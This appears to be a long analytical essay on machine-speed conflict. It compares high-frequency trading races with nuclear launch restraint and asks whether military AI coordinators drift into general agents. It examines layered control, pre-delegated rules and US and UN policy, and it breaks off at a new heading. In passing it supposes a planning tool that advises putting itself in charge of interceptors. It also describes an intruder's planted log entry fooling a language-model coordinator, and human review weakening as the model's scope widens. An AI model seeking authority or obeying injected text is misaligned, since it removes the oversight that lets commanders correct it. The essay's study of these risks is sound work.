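Traders have competed on speed as the argument predicts. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied E-Minis, the Chicago contracts involved in the flash crash, and a New York fund that tracks the same share index. When the price in one city moves, the price in the other is briefly out of date. The fastest firm can trade at the old price and take a nearly certain profit from whoever was still offering it. Firms that offer prices therefore need speed too, to cancel old offers before someone takes them.

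In 2010 Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago, at a cost of about $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had cut it to about 8, and the cable was out of date. The typical profit opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but Budish and his co-authors found that the profit per opportunity stayed about the same. The firms' heavy spending determined which of them got the money, and it made the prices that investors saw correct a few milliseconds sooner.

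This fits the prisoner's dilemma well. Suppose two firms each make $5 million a year from such gaps, and a faster line costs $3 million. A firm that buys the line alone takes all $10 million and is $2 million better off, while its rival loses $5 million. If both buy it, they share the profits as before, and each is $3 million worse off.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured the costs in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using all the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary trading records leave out. Each of the largest companies' shares had about one race a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Six firms had over 80% of both the wins and the losses. The prize in each race was tiny, and the total came to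 about £42 for every £1 million traded. The researchers estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets. The global figure is much less certain than the London results because they extrapolated it from one exchange in one autumn.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the race by having exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only from news that arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second of each interval, or 0.1% of the time. The rest of the time, firms would have to compete on price. Exchanges have been slow to adopt this, partly because they earn money by selling fast connections. Taiwan's exchange, which had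 long matched orders in batches, went the other way and switched to continuous trading in 2020.

The traders did not go back to human decisions after accidents either. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight needed a rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year. The other firms kept trading at full speed because Knight bore most of the loss itself.

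### Nuclear launch

Nuclear powers have had strong reasons to hurry since the 1960s. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. Once officers have detected an attack, checked it and reached the president, he might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. Software could decide sooner, yet the United States has kept the decision with the president, and the other nuclear states are also believed to leave it with people.

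False alarms were one reason not to automate nuclear launch. The best known is the one Stanislav Petrov doubted in 1983. Another came on 9 November 1979, when computers at the North American air-defence command displayed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing. Launching automatically on the first report would have started a nuclear war.

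The Soviet Union came closest to automating. Its leaders feared that American missiles in Europe could kill them before they gave an order, and in 1985 they put a system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", into service. According to the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with the high command and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman writes that the designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet leadership rejected it.

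Rendall and colleagues treat Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suspect that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If Hoffman is right, the precedent is only partial, because the software passed the authority to launch to people, who would still have had to use it. Perimeter may also have reduced the pressure to act quickly, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to find out whether a warning is real. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the system was still on duty, but outsiders cannot check whether it works as it did in 1985.

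Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep that control, while Russia had made no comparable pledge. None of these statements is legally binding, and they are no easier to verify than other promises about software. They also cover only the decision to use the weapons, so a president could keep the final say and still rely on AI for the warning and the list of options, with very little time to question either.

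### Why traders automated and nuclear powers did not

A person always loses a race that lasts 10 millionths of a second, so the traders had no workable slow option, and l was the firm's whole profit from that kind of trading. A nuclear power whose submarines would survive a first strike loses much less by waiting. Its g is also small, because the enemy's submarines would survive too, so launching sooner wouldn't win the war.

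The consequences of a mistake differ even more. A trading firm can go bankrupt, whereas a mistaken nuclear launch would probably bring retaliation on the state that made it. Traders could also measure their costs, because they could test their software in hundreds of races a day for each popular share, but no state can use an automatic launch system to learn how often it errs.

In the game, trading resembles the case where both sides automate and end up worse off, while nuclear launch between states with secure submarines resembles the case where neither automates. The treaties and pledges can't explain that restraint, since the pledges came decades after it began. But if a state's forces became vulnerable to a first strike, l would rise sharply, and the state might automate on suspicion alone. The Soviet leaders who ordered Perimeter feared such a strike. The evidence for restraint comes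 entirely from peacetime and crises, because no two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes.

Military coordination includes tasks of both kinds. Cyber defenders face frequent attacks, can undo many of their mistakes, and can measure how often their software is wrong, so they resemble the traders, except that their automation threatens nobody. Software that picks targets among a nuclear rival's radars and command posts is more like the launch decision, even if every weapon it uses is conventional. Both kinds of task can also involve the same network. If an automated cyber attack spread to the computers that carry a rival's nuclear warnings, an otherwise minor mistake would become extremely dangerous.

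## Does an automated coordinator become a general agent?

An automated coordinator becomes a general agent when people let it work across many kinds of task, choose its own steps and carry them out. The need to handle unexpected attacks pushes coordinators in this direction, since an enemy can combine attacks in ways that nobody wrote a rule for. The need for speed alone doesn't, because the fastest controllers are the narrowest. A state can also acquire a general agent without deciding to, by connecting tools and approving actions one at a time.

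### One attack, four coordinators

Suppose an enemy attacks an air base in three ways at once. An intruder controls a server on the base's network, a jammer disrupts the radio link from the main radar, and 12 drones approach from the south. The drones are 6 kilometres away and fly at 40 metres a second, so they will arrive in two and a half minutes. The base has tools for each problem, including software that isolates servers, a program that reassigns radio frequencies, cameras, and 15 interceptor drones.

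When jamming breaks the radar link during the attack, the base switches to a backup link that runs through the intruder's server. The intruder can then add 24 false drones approaching from the north to the radar picture. Each event looks ordinary on its own, so the coordinator has to detect the connection between them.

A fixed rulebook is a set of instructions such as "if the radar link fails, use the backup". It responds within milliseconds, and officers can read and test every rule beforehand. But here, applying a sensible rule leads into the trap. When an attack fits no category, a rulebook applies whichever rule happens to match, or does nothing.

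An optimiser assigns tools to known tasks, as air-defence software does when it pairs interceptors with missiles. Here it would treat all 36 drones on the screen as real. If it spread its 15 interceptors among them at random and none missed, about five would hit real drones and seven real drones would get through.

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. People specify which actions it may use, what each one requires and what each one changes. The planner might find a combination that nobody wrote down, such as isolating the server, doing without the backup link and aiming with the cameras, but only if someone had specified that an intruder on that server can falsify the radar picture. Search time also grows quickly with the length of the plan. With 20 possible actions, there are 3.2 million five-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second would need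 about three seconds to check them all, but about seven hours to check every eight-step plan. In practice, planners skip unpromising branches and return the best plan they have when time runs out.

Given the instruction "protect the base", a language model can read the alerts and logs, pick tools, look at the results and revise its plan. It might notice that the northern drones appeared just after the link changed, and turn a camera north to check, although nobody had prepared it for this trick. It might also settle on a plausible but false explanation. Because it takes instructions in ordinary language, it can mistake text in its data for an instruction. The intruder might fool it with a log entry that lists the southern drones as part of a friendly exercise, but the entry would have no effect on a rulebook.

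### Four tests of agency

A design is closer to a general agent if it can handle more kinds of task, chooses its own subgoals (intermediate aims that nobody gave it), keeps pursuing an aim over time, and can act without approval.

| | Fixed rulebook | Optimiser | Planner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Milliseconds or less | Fraction of a second | Seconds, if the search is small | Seconds to minutes |
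| Attack that fits no category | Misapplies a rule or does nothing | Solves the wrong problem | Recombines the listed actions | Forms a new explanation, right or wrong |
| Breadth of tasks | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Choice of subgoals | None | None | Within the listed actions | Open |
| Persistence | One response | One assignment | One plan | As long as people let it run |
| Authority to act | People decide | People decide | People decide | People decide |

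A coordinator's authority to act doesn't depend on its design. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, comparing tools with agents. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool displays the action while an agent carries it out. A programmer could therefore turn any of the four designs from an adviser into an actor by changing its last step. The Phalanx gun has full authority but does only one task, whereas a language model that only gives advice can cover many tasks but has to wait for a person.

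A general agent must have breadth, choose its own steps, and have the authority to act. Of the four designs, only the language model readily combines all three. Persistence isn't part of the definition, but it affects how much harm a mistake can do, because a model that starts afresh after each attack can't pursue a mistaken aim for a week.

The base may have good reason to use a planner, a middle option between following a rulebook and putting a language model in charge. If 30 yes-or-no facts matter to the base's defence, they can combine in more than a billion ways. One good rule may cover millions of those combinations, but officers can't foresee which ones will need an exception. With a planner, officers would only have to describe each action once, and the software would work out the combinations. A broad portfolio therefore doesn't necessarily need a general agent.

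In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) also favour a mixture. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. They say rule-based systems are easy to interpret, while systems that learn directly from raw data are quick but hard to explain. Newer AI methods adapt well but have problems with security and robustness. They object that existing planning systems each cover only one domain, and propose an architecture that combines all three approaches. This supports connecting the tools, but it doesn't require giving one model an open-ended goal. The architecture is only a proposal, so it offers no evidence of how such a mixture performs in combat.

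### Branwen's case that tools become agents

Branwen, an independent writer, argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. Part of his argument is that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process, but he also says people may stop contributing even when they have time. His example is "advanced chess", in which human players consult chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but later they mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, by his account, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

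He also argues that agents are better at working things out, because a system that chooses what to examine and which data to request can learn more than one that has to take whatever people give it. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Go programs trained only on human games can fail against a strategy so bad that no human in the data tried it. This matters a great deal in war, because an enemy looks for situations that the defender's data don't cover.

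Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can do everything a tool does and sometimes more, because it can always choose not to act. He notes that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. Real attacks on air bases are too rare to supply much of that data, and an agent that learns from its mistakes might shoot down a friendly transport plane. The proof also leaves out what it takes to make sure that an agent is safe to use.

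He also uses "agent" too broadly. His examples of useful actions include a network choosing which part of an image to study and training software choosing its next batch of data. Those choices improve the result without giving the system any authority outside the computer. AlphaGo learned by acting, yet it only plays Go. The base could likewise train software on millions of simulated attacks and then install a version that only steers interceptors.

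Some of his commercial evidence also points to narrow agents. YouTube used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. It switched to software that chose recommendations based on their later effects, and the lead developer called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new software acts on its own, but it only recommends videos. The programs that took over high-speed share trading also do very little except trade.

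Competition strongly pressures a state to give software authority, but much less to make it broad. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that someone hacks a whole fleet of drones could slow the change, though he expects the pressure to remain.

The coordinator's generality may come from the market instead. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superintelligent AI, points out that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it. A defence ministry might therefore buy a general agent because that is what companies sell, even if a planner would have been enough.

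### Drexler's case that services are enough

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a society can have every capability of a general agent without building one. He argues that people value AI for services such as driving, translation and design, and that many bounded services, including one that develops new services, could together cover every task.

He compares the range of possible tasks to a surface and each service to a tile that covers part of it. A coordinating system sends each task to the nearest tile. If a task falls into a gap, a slower service adapts an old tile or makes a new one. He cites a translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small "expert" networks. These networks had specialised during training without anyone assigning their specialities.

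The weak point in a fight is the time it takes to make a tile. If the enemy uses an unfamiliar drone, the base may have a service that can develop a countermeasure, but only two and a half minutes to do so. An enemy who knows where the gaps are will attack through them.

Drexler expects competition to move tactical control to AI, as with missile guidance. He doesn't expect this for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, the criteria are less clear and there is usually more time. He argues that if an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose quickly from them. Leaders can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does.

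Defending the base falls between Drexler's two levels. It combines several services, so it is harder than steering a missile, but it lasts only minutes, so it is much more urgent than national strategy. A quick choice from a list might also contribute as little as the 20-second checks that one Israeli officer described. Drexler thinks surprises that demand a fast, large-scale change of strategy will be rare, but an enemy has a strong reason to create them.

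Language models have weakened another part of Drexler's case. He argued that packing every ability into one agent would add complexity for little reward, but a single language model can now translate, write code and interpret a log, so one system can gain breadth fairly easily. That doesn't show that the base needs a broad system in charge. It could have one copy of the model read logs and another draft frequency plans, and let neither fire anything.

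Services might also behave like an agent once they are connected. Drexler concedes this, saying there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on an AI safety forum, describes how good advice could lead to this. In its example, someone asks a planning tool for the best use of the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. If an officer asks the base's planner how to stop 12 drones in 150 seconds, it might correctly answer that the interceptors should take their orders from it.

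Branwen and Drexler disagree largely about what counts as an agent. Branwen includes almost any system that selects actions. Drexler argues mainly against a single, opaque system that modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world. Suppose the base's coordinator is given the goal of stopping this attack, plans across the network, radios and interceptors, acts without approval, and shuts down after ten minutes. Branwen would call it an agent, and Drexler could call it a bounded service. Because the coordinator also has the breadth, choice of steps and authority of a general agent, a state could follow Drexler's advice and still build one.

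### Why the fastest controllers are narrow

In 2025 large commercial language models typically produced about 50 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At 100 tokens a second, 3,000 tokens of reasoning take 30 seconds, and a 300-token plan takes another 3. The model may need another round of reasoning and planning each time it checks a result and revises the plan. The base would have time for four such rounds before the drones arrived.

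Special hardware is much faster. In August 2025 the chip company Cerebras advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. At that rate, each round would take just over a second. Newer hardware may be faster still, but at 3,000 tokens a second one token takes about 330 microseconds. If a jammer waited that long before returning a radar's pulse, the false aircraft would appear 50 kilometres behind the real one.

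The gap is hard to close because a model with broad knowledge needs a lot of computation. A language model performs billions of calculations for each token, drawing on what it has learned about subjects from radio to law. A jammer can respond at once with a small circuit because its response depends on almost nothing except the pulse it has just received. Jamming or a cut cable could also break the base's connection to a distant data centre, so the base may have to run a smaller, less capable model on its own computers.

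Speed and generality therefore matter most at different times. Only a narrow controller can respond in under a second, while people can often coordinate the response themselves if they have ten minutes. At 2025 speeds, a general model has an advantage over people mainly when the response window is between about half a minute and a few minutes, though faster chips could lower that minimum to about a second. The attack on the base falls within that range. But the argument from machine-speed conflict supports a general agent only if the attack is also too novel for a planner that works from a list of actions. Such attacks surely happen, but they are a small part of what people call machine-speed conflict.

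### A slow planner above fast controllers

The natural solution is to arrange the designs in layers. A general planner at the top works out what is happening and sets aims and limits. Below it, optimisers assign interceptors and frequencies, and fixed controllers handle steering and jamming.

At the base, the planner might flag the northern drones as possibly false. It would then instruct the optimiser to reserve 12 interceptors for the south until a camera confirmed a northern target, limit the jammer to three frequencies, and block the network software from isolating the server that schedules fuel. The lower layers could then act in milliseconds without further input from the planner.

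The limits have to stay safe until the planner updates them. If it sends new orders every 15 seconds, a controller that runs once a millisecond goes through 15,000 cycles between them. Orders could be set to expire, so that permission to fire at anything in the south lasts, for example, 60 seconds. But then somebody has to decide what the controller should do if contact fails. If it stops firing, the base is exposed, and if it continues, it may hit a returning aircraft.

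A person can still approve the top layer's orders if there are few enough of them. In the example, the model takes 33 seconds to produce a plan. An officer who spent 30 seconds reviewing it would leave almost a minute and a half for the interceptors. But if the model sent her a revised plan every 30 seconds, she would have no time for anything else.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by US Army researchers, describes a similar division of labour and illustrates its ideas with invented stories. In one, jamming starts much earlier than a major expected, and his planning software suggests three alternatives to the current plan. He asks the software how the two with the best chance of success differ, compares them, and picks one within minutes. Each unit has its own copy of the software, which helps it predict what the other units will do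 when their radios fail. The story only shows what the researchers hope for, but in it a person still makes the choice, while the software does much of the work that requires breadth.

The top layer is a general agent only if it can issue orders on its own authority. Fast lower layers don't require it to have that authority, because the limits they need are set in advance. Whether a person can set those limits depends on how often they have to change.

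### How a coordinator's scope can widen

A general agent can appear without anyone deciding to build one. Suppose the ministry buys a language model that only summarises alerts for its analyst. She gets tired of copying the model's queries into the detector, so technicians connect the two. A year later they have connected 20 tools. She has approved the isolation of test servers 300 times and never refused, so her manager lets the model isolate them without her approval. One night, when the ministry is short of staff, she stops giving the model one alert at a time and tells it to keep the network clean until morning. By then it has taken 400 actions, too many for her to read, so she asks for a one-page summary.

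The model now scores higher on all four tests because it covers more tasks, chooses more of its own subgoals, works for longer and has more authority. Each change saved time and seemed reasonable, but the ministry never considered whether it wanted a general agent.

Careful approval of each action doesn't prevent this. If the ministry has approved 30 actions, the model can combine them in 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. It may be harmless to isolate a server or to take its backup offline for maintenance, but doing both stops the fuel deliveries. A board that authorises one task at a time, like the US Army's for its cyber agents, would also have to test combinations or limit how many actions an agent may chain.

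Summaries weaken the remaining review because they leave out any mistakes the model hasn't noticed. Suppose 8 of the 400 actions were wrong. If the analyst checked 10 at random against the original logs, she would have less than a one in five chance of finding any of the mistakes. If she checked 100, the chance would be about 90%, but the checking would take most of her morning.

Software can also acquire an aim that nobody chose through the way an organisation improves it. Branwen's example is Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as a model of a harmless tool. Branwen assumes that Google constantly tests changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase use, and he notes that drivers who follow the directions change the traffic. He concludes that Google Maps has in effect become an agent that pursues more use. If the ministry kept whichever version of its coordinator closed the most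 alerts, it would similarly be selecting for closed alerts rather than a safe network.

Some people want this widening. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) predicts that agentic systems will take more consequential actions, while commanders step in only for the most crucial decisions. The company proposes that commanders supervise instead of approving every action, and expects that some systems may have to operate fully autonomously for long periods when jamming cuts them off. It also calls for realistic testing and clear limits. Scale AI sells such systems to the Pentagon, so its paper is better evidence of what suppliers hope for than of what armed forces have done.

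McDowell and colleagues also expect machines to take over more and more subtasks, although they reject replacing the staff. A sergeant in another of their stories starts by checking how the machines have interpreted simple things such as targets. As the machines improve, she moves on to judging the danger in whole phases of an operation. That is a sensible use of her time if the machines really have improved, but she is now less likely to see a mistake about a single target.

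### How to tell whether it is happening

An armed force could detect this widening in its own records. Every few months it could count the tools its coordinator can use, the actions the system may take without approval, and the steps it took that no one had asked for, along with the longest time it worked unattended. If all of these grew while the official description still said "decision support", the force would be acquiring a general agent by accident. If the numbers levelled off, or commanders regularly withdrew permissions after mistakes, there would be much less cause for concern. Armed forces seldom publish such figures, so outsiders can't yet tell which pattern is more common.

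The rate at which reviewers reject the system's proposals is harder to interpret, because a fall could mean that the proposals have improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading them. The force could find out which by planting faulty proposals. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 in the first month but only 6 of 20 a year later, they would have become less careful.

A different test would show whether the base needs a general agent. The force could run the same surprise attacks against a planner with a fixed list of actions and against a language model that chooses its own steps. If the planner did as well, the language model's wider range of actions would have added nothing. If the true success rates were 70% for one design and 85% for the other, detecting the difference reliably would take about 120 exercises with each, which is practical in simulation but not with real drones. The attackers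 would have to be free to invent new tricks, because designers who knew the list of surprises could add the right actions to the planner.

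## Can a state keep pace without handing coordination to AI?

A state can keep pace in much of machine-speed conflict without handing coordination to AI, as long as its officers have foreseen the situation or its forces can survive the first attack. Any alternative to AI coordination has to work within the time available to respond or lengthen it, keep the coordinating software narrow, and protect the state even if its rival doesn't adopt anything similar. Rules written in advance and sturdier networks do well by these standards. Agreements between states do worse, mainly because it is hard to check what a rival's software does.

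### A rule for isolating a server

Pre-delegation does hand some coordination to software, but the software can be a page of rules. Suppose the ministry writes this one for compromised servers:

| Part of the rule | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The detector is at least 95% sure of an intruder, and the server is sending data to an address it has never contacted before |
| Permitted action | Block all the server's traffic except the analyst's own connection, for at most five servers at once and none on the protected list |
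| Time limit | 60 minutes |
| Automatic reversal | The software restores the traffic when the time is up, unless the analyst has extended the block |
| Review | The analyst on duty examines each isolated server. An engineer from outside the shift checks the logs the next day, and only he can change the rule |

The software could act within a second of the alert. If the detector notices the intruder at once, that is soon enough even for the 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike recorded. The rule also works whatever the rival does, because it affects only the ministry's own machines.

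The time limit is hard to choose. With a 60-minute limit and 15 alerts an hour, about one block in 150 would expire before the analyst had dealt with it. With a 30-minute limit, it would be one in 12. But on a night with 19 alerts an hour, more than a third would expire even with the 60-minute limit, and the software would reconnect servers that still had intruders on them. The ministry could reduce this risk by having the software call a second analyst after 45 minutes.

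An attacker who learns the rule can turn it against the ministry. The limit of five servers keeps him from tricking the ministry into shutting down its own network by making healthy machines look infected, but he could still use up the five blocks on unimportant servers and then attack a sixth. The software should therefore wake someone as soon as it reaches the limit.

An analyst who cannot change the settings cannot lower the threshold to clear the queue, which is one of the shortcuts that Hill and Gerras expect from overloaded officers. The US Army's board for its cyber agents applies a similar principle.

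Precise conditions matter even more when the action is dangerous. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war. Being unable to reach the president is a poor condition for using nuclear weapons, because a broken telephone line can cause it as easily as an attack can.

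### Command by intent

No rule covers a situation its author didn't foresee. Armies have long dealt with surprises through mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy.

Mission command, which lets units decide for themselves how to carry out their orders, can save a lot of time without AI. If a unit would otherwise need approval from three headquarters in turn, and each takes ten minutes, it saves half an hour. The German commanders of 1940 gained some of their speed this way. Mission command also works when jamming cuts a unit off from headquarters, and a state can adopt it whether or not its enemy does. It is still too slow for a missile that arrives in 30 seconds, unless the crew has prepared its rules in advance.

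*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the idea of command to machines, as an alternative to "meaningful human control", the phrase many people in the debate over autonomous weapons use for the human role they want to protect. The paper argues that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail, which becomes impractical when one soldier has many robots.

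They describe mission command as four functions. The commander establishes the intent, assigns roles and responsibilities, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. In the Australian doctrine they use, the intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state. For the ministry, it might be "keep fuel moving until morning, even if the office systems go down, and don't touch the hospital's network".

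A human technician could follow that order because she knows what the ministry does and can guess what the minister would regret. Software would have to work out which servers matter to the fuel deliveries, which tools to use and when to stop. The less the order specifies, the more steps the software has to choose, so software that can act on a broad intent is close to being a general agent. Hepworth and colleagues offer a way to govern such software more than to do without it.

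They also doubt that every principle of mission command applies to machines, and answer "Yes and No" for several. Trust is an obvious difficulty. In the Australian doctrine, trust between commander and subordinate is mutual and rests on competence in the assigned task. A commander can test a machine's competence at stopping drones, but the order is most useful in situations nobody has tested.

In a narrower version, the minister would state the aim and her staff, rather than the software, would turn it into a protected list, time limits and permitted actions for the night. This is pre-delegation with more recent rules, and it works if the situation changes over hours rather than minutes.

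### Automatic action only where people can undo it

The Cipher Brief essay suggested different rules depending on whether people can reverse and contain an action. A false alarm does less harm if the action can be reversed quickly. Suppose an intruder left on a server would do 10 units of harm, and each hour of wrongly isolating a server does 5. If a healthy server would stay cut off for eight hours until the morning shift, a false alarm does 40 units of harm, and isolation makes sense only when an intruder is more than 80% likely. If the block ends after an hour, a false alarm does 5 units of harm and isolation makes sense above 33%, so the ministry can act earlier, on weaker evidence.

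Blocking an address, withdrawing a password and moving a radio to another frequency are easy to undo, while firing a missile or wiping a disk is not. Many steps fall in between because reversing the action doesn't reverse its consequences. A hospital's server might be offline for only ten minutes, but a surgeon could need a patient's records during that time. Breaking into the attacker's computer is worse, since attackers often work through machines they have hijacked from someone else, and the machine's owner will still know about the intrusion even if software stops it in a second.

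The rule limits the coordinator to a short list of defensive actions. Applying it to a warship would be a mistake, because it would also forbid automatic missile defence. For a warship, a limit on distance serves the same purpose. Nobody can recall a shell from the Phalanx gun, but the gun's short range keeps the effects of any mistake close to the ship.

A rival may accept no such limit and let its software launch strikes. The restrained state will then sometimes shoot second, and whether it can withstand that depends on how much it loses in the first minutes.

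### Making the first blow matter less

A state can limit how much it loses to a faster rival. In the two-state game, a state had no reason to match a fast rival if that loss was small enough. Segmented networks, backups, protected radio links, dispersed forces and decoys can all reduce the loss, and a state can adopt them without the rival's agreement.

Segmentation divides a network into parts with barriers between them. If an intruder needs 29 minutes, the average breakout time, to cross each barrier, then he needs 116 minutes to reach the database behind four of them. An analyst with 18 alerts an hour would be too late in 38% of cases with one barrier and in about 2% with four. The benefit disappears if the intruder steals an administrator's password that opens every part, or if nobody notices him at the first barrier.

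A separate copy helped the shipping company Maersk recover from the NotPetya malware in 2017. The malware wiped the servers that controlled access to the company's network at offices around the world. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk used that copy to help rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The company still lost some $250 million to $300 million, so a backup limits the harm from a fast attack but does not eliminate it. Maersk's copy survived by luck, but a ministry can keep one disconnected on purpose.

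Ukraine, for example, lifted a ban on storing government data in public cloud services a week before Russia invaded in February 2022, then moved much of the data to data centres abroad. In June 2022, Microsoft, which provided some of that storage and had an interest in praising it, reported that an early Russian missile attack had targeted a government data centre. If such an attack had destroyed the only copy of the data, faster coordination afterwards could not have restored it.

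Dispersal works in a similar way for aircraft. If 24 aircraft stand in 24 known shelters, an enemy with 40 accurate missiles can destroy them all. If they are spread over 96 shelters and the enemy can't tell which are occupied, the same 40 missiles will destroy ten aircraft on average. The commander would have about 14 left and could decide what to do with them the next day. But sensors that find the occupied shelters would remove most of the benefit, so an enemy with good AI tools for analysing images can partly undo this defence.

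Decoys can also make automatic rules more reliable. No legitimate user has reason to log in to a fake server, so an alert from one is nearly always real. A rule that isolates whichever machine the login came from would therefore rarely isolate the wrong machine. If half the servers on a network are fakes, an intruder who picks at random has an 88% chance of touching at least one in his first three attempts.

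Radio links that hop between frequencies or use a narrow beam are harder to jam, so fewer drones would have to finish an attack alone.

These measures cost money every day, whereas a faster coordinator may look cheap. Staff also dislike extra barriers and look for ways around them. In some cases, the time available to decide can't be extended. A frigate can't disperse, and once a sea-skimming missile has appeared over the horizon, the crew has to rely on rules they have already written.

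### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets conditions on these weapons but doesn't ban them. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the responsible office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense).

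Its best-known requirement is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by deciding where, when and why to switch a weapon on, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. So Phalanx in automatic mode and a drone that waits for a human command can both comply.

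The directive also requires the military to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for more instructions. If it changes by learning, the military must test it again. Senior officials must approve any autonomous weapon the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, though Congress must now be told of any waiver.

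The directive doesn't cover most of the coordination at issue in the argument from machine-speed conflict. It expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that breaks into a rival's network. It also excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover most planning software. If a program draws up a list of targets and an officer approves it, the missiles then fired count as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the targets. The directive sets no minimum time for the officer's review.

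CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. A system such as Agent Network would then have to go through the review. So might every database that contributes to a strike, so the Pentagon would have to define which software counts as a weapon system.

In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the existing text has no testing procedures specific to AI. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revision by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. It may have finished one without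 announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

### The 2023 declaration and the UN talks

A state's own policy can't slow a rival, and international agreements have so far done little to slow rivals either. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI in general, including planning software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It isn't legally binding, and it has no procedure for checking whether states keep their promises.

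The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the member states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

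About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

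*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the experts had at least agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, and that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. A treaty on those could restrict the drone that carries out a strike and still allow software to choose the plan, assign the drones and attack the enemy's network.

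### The US–China channel

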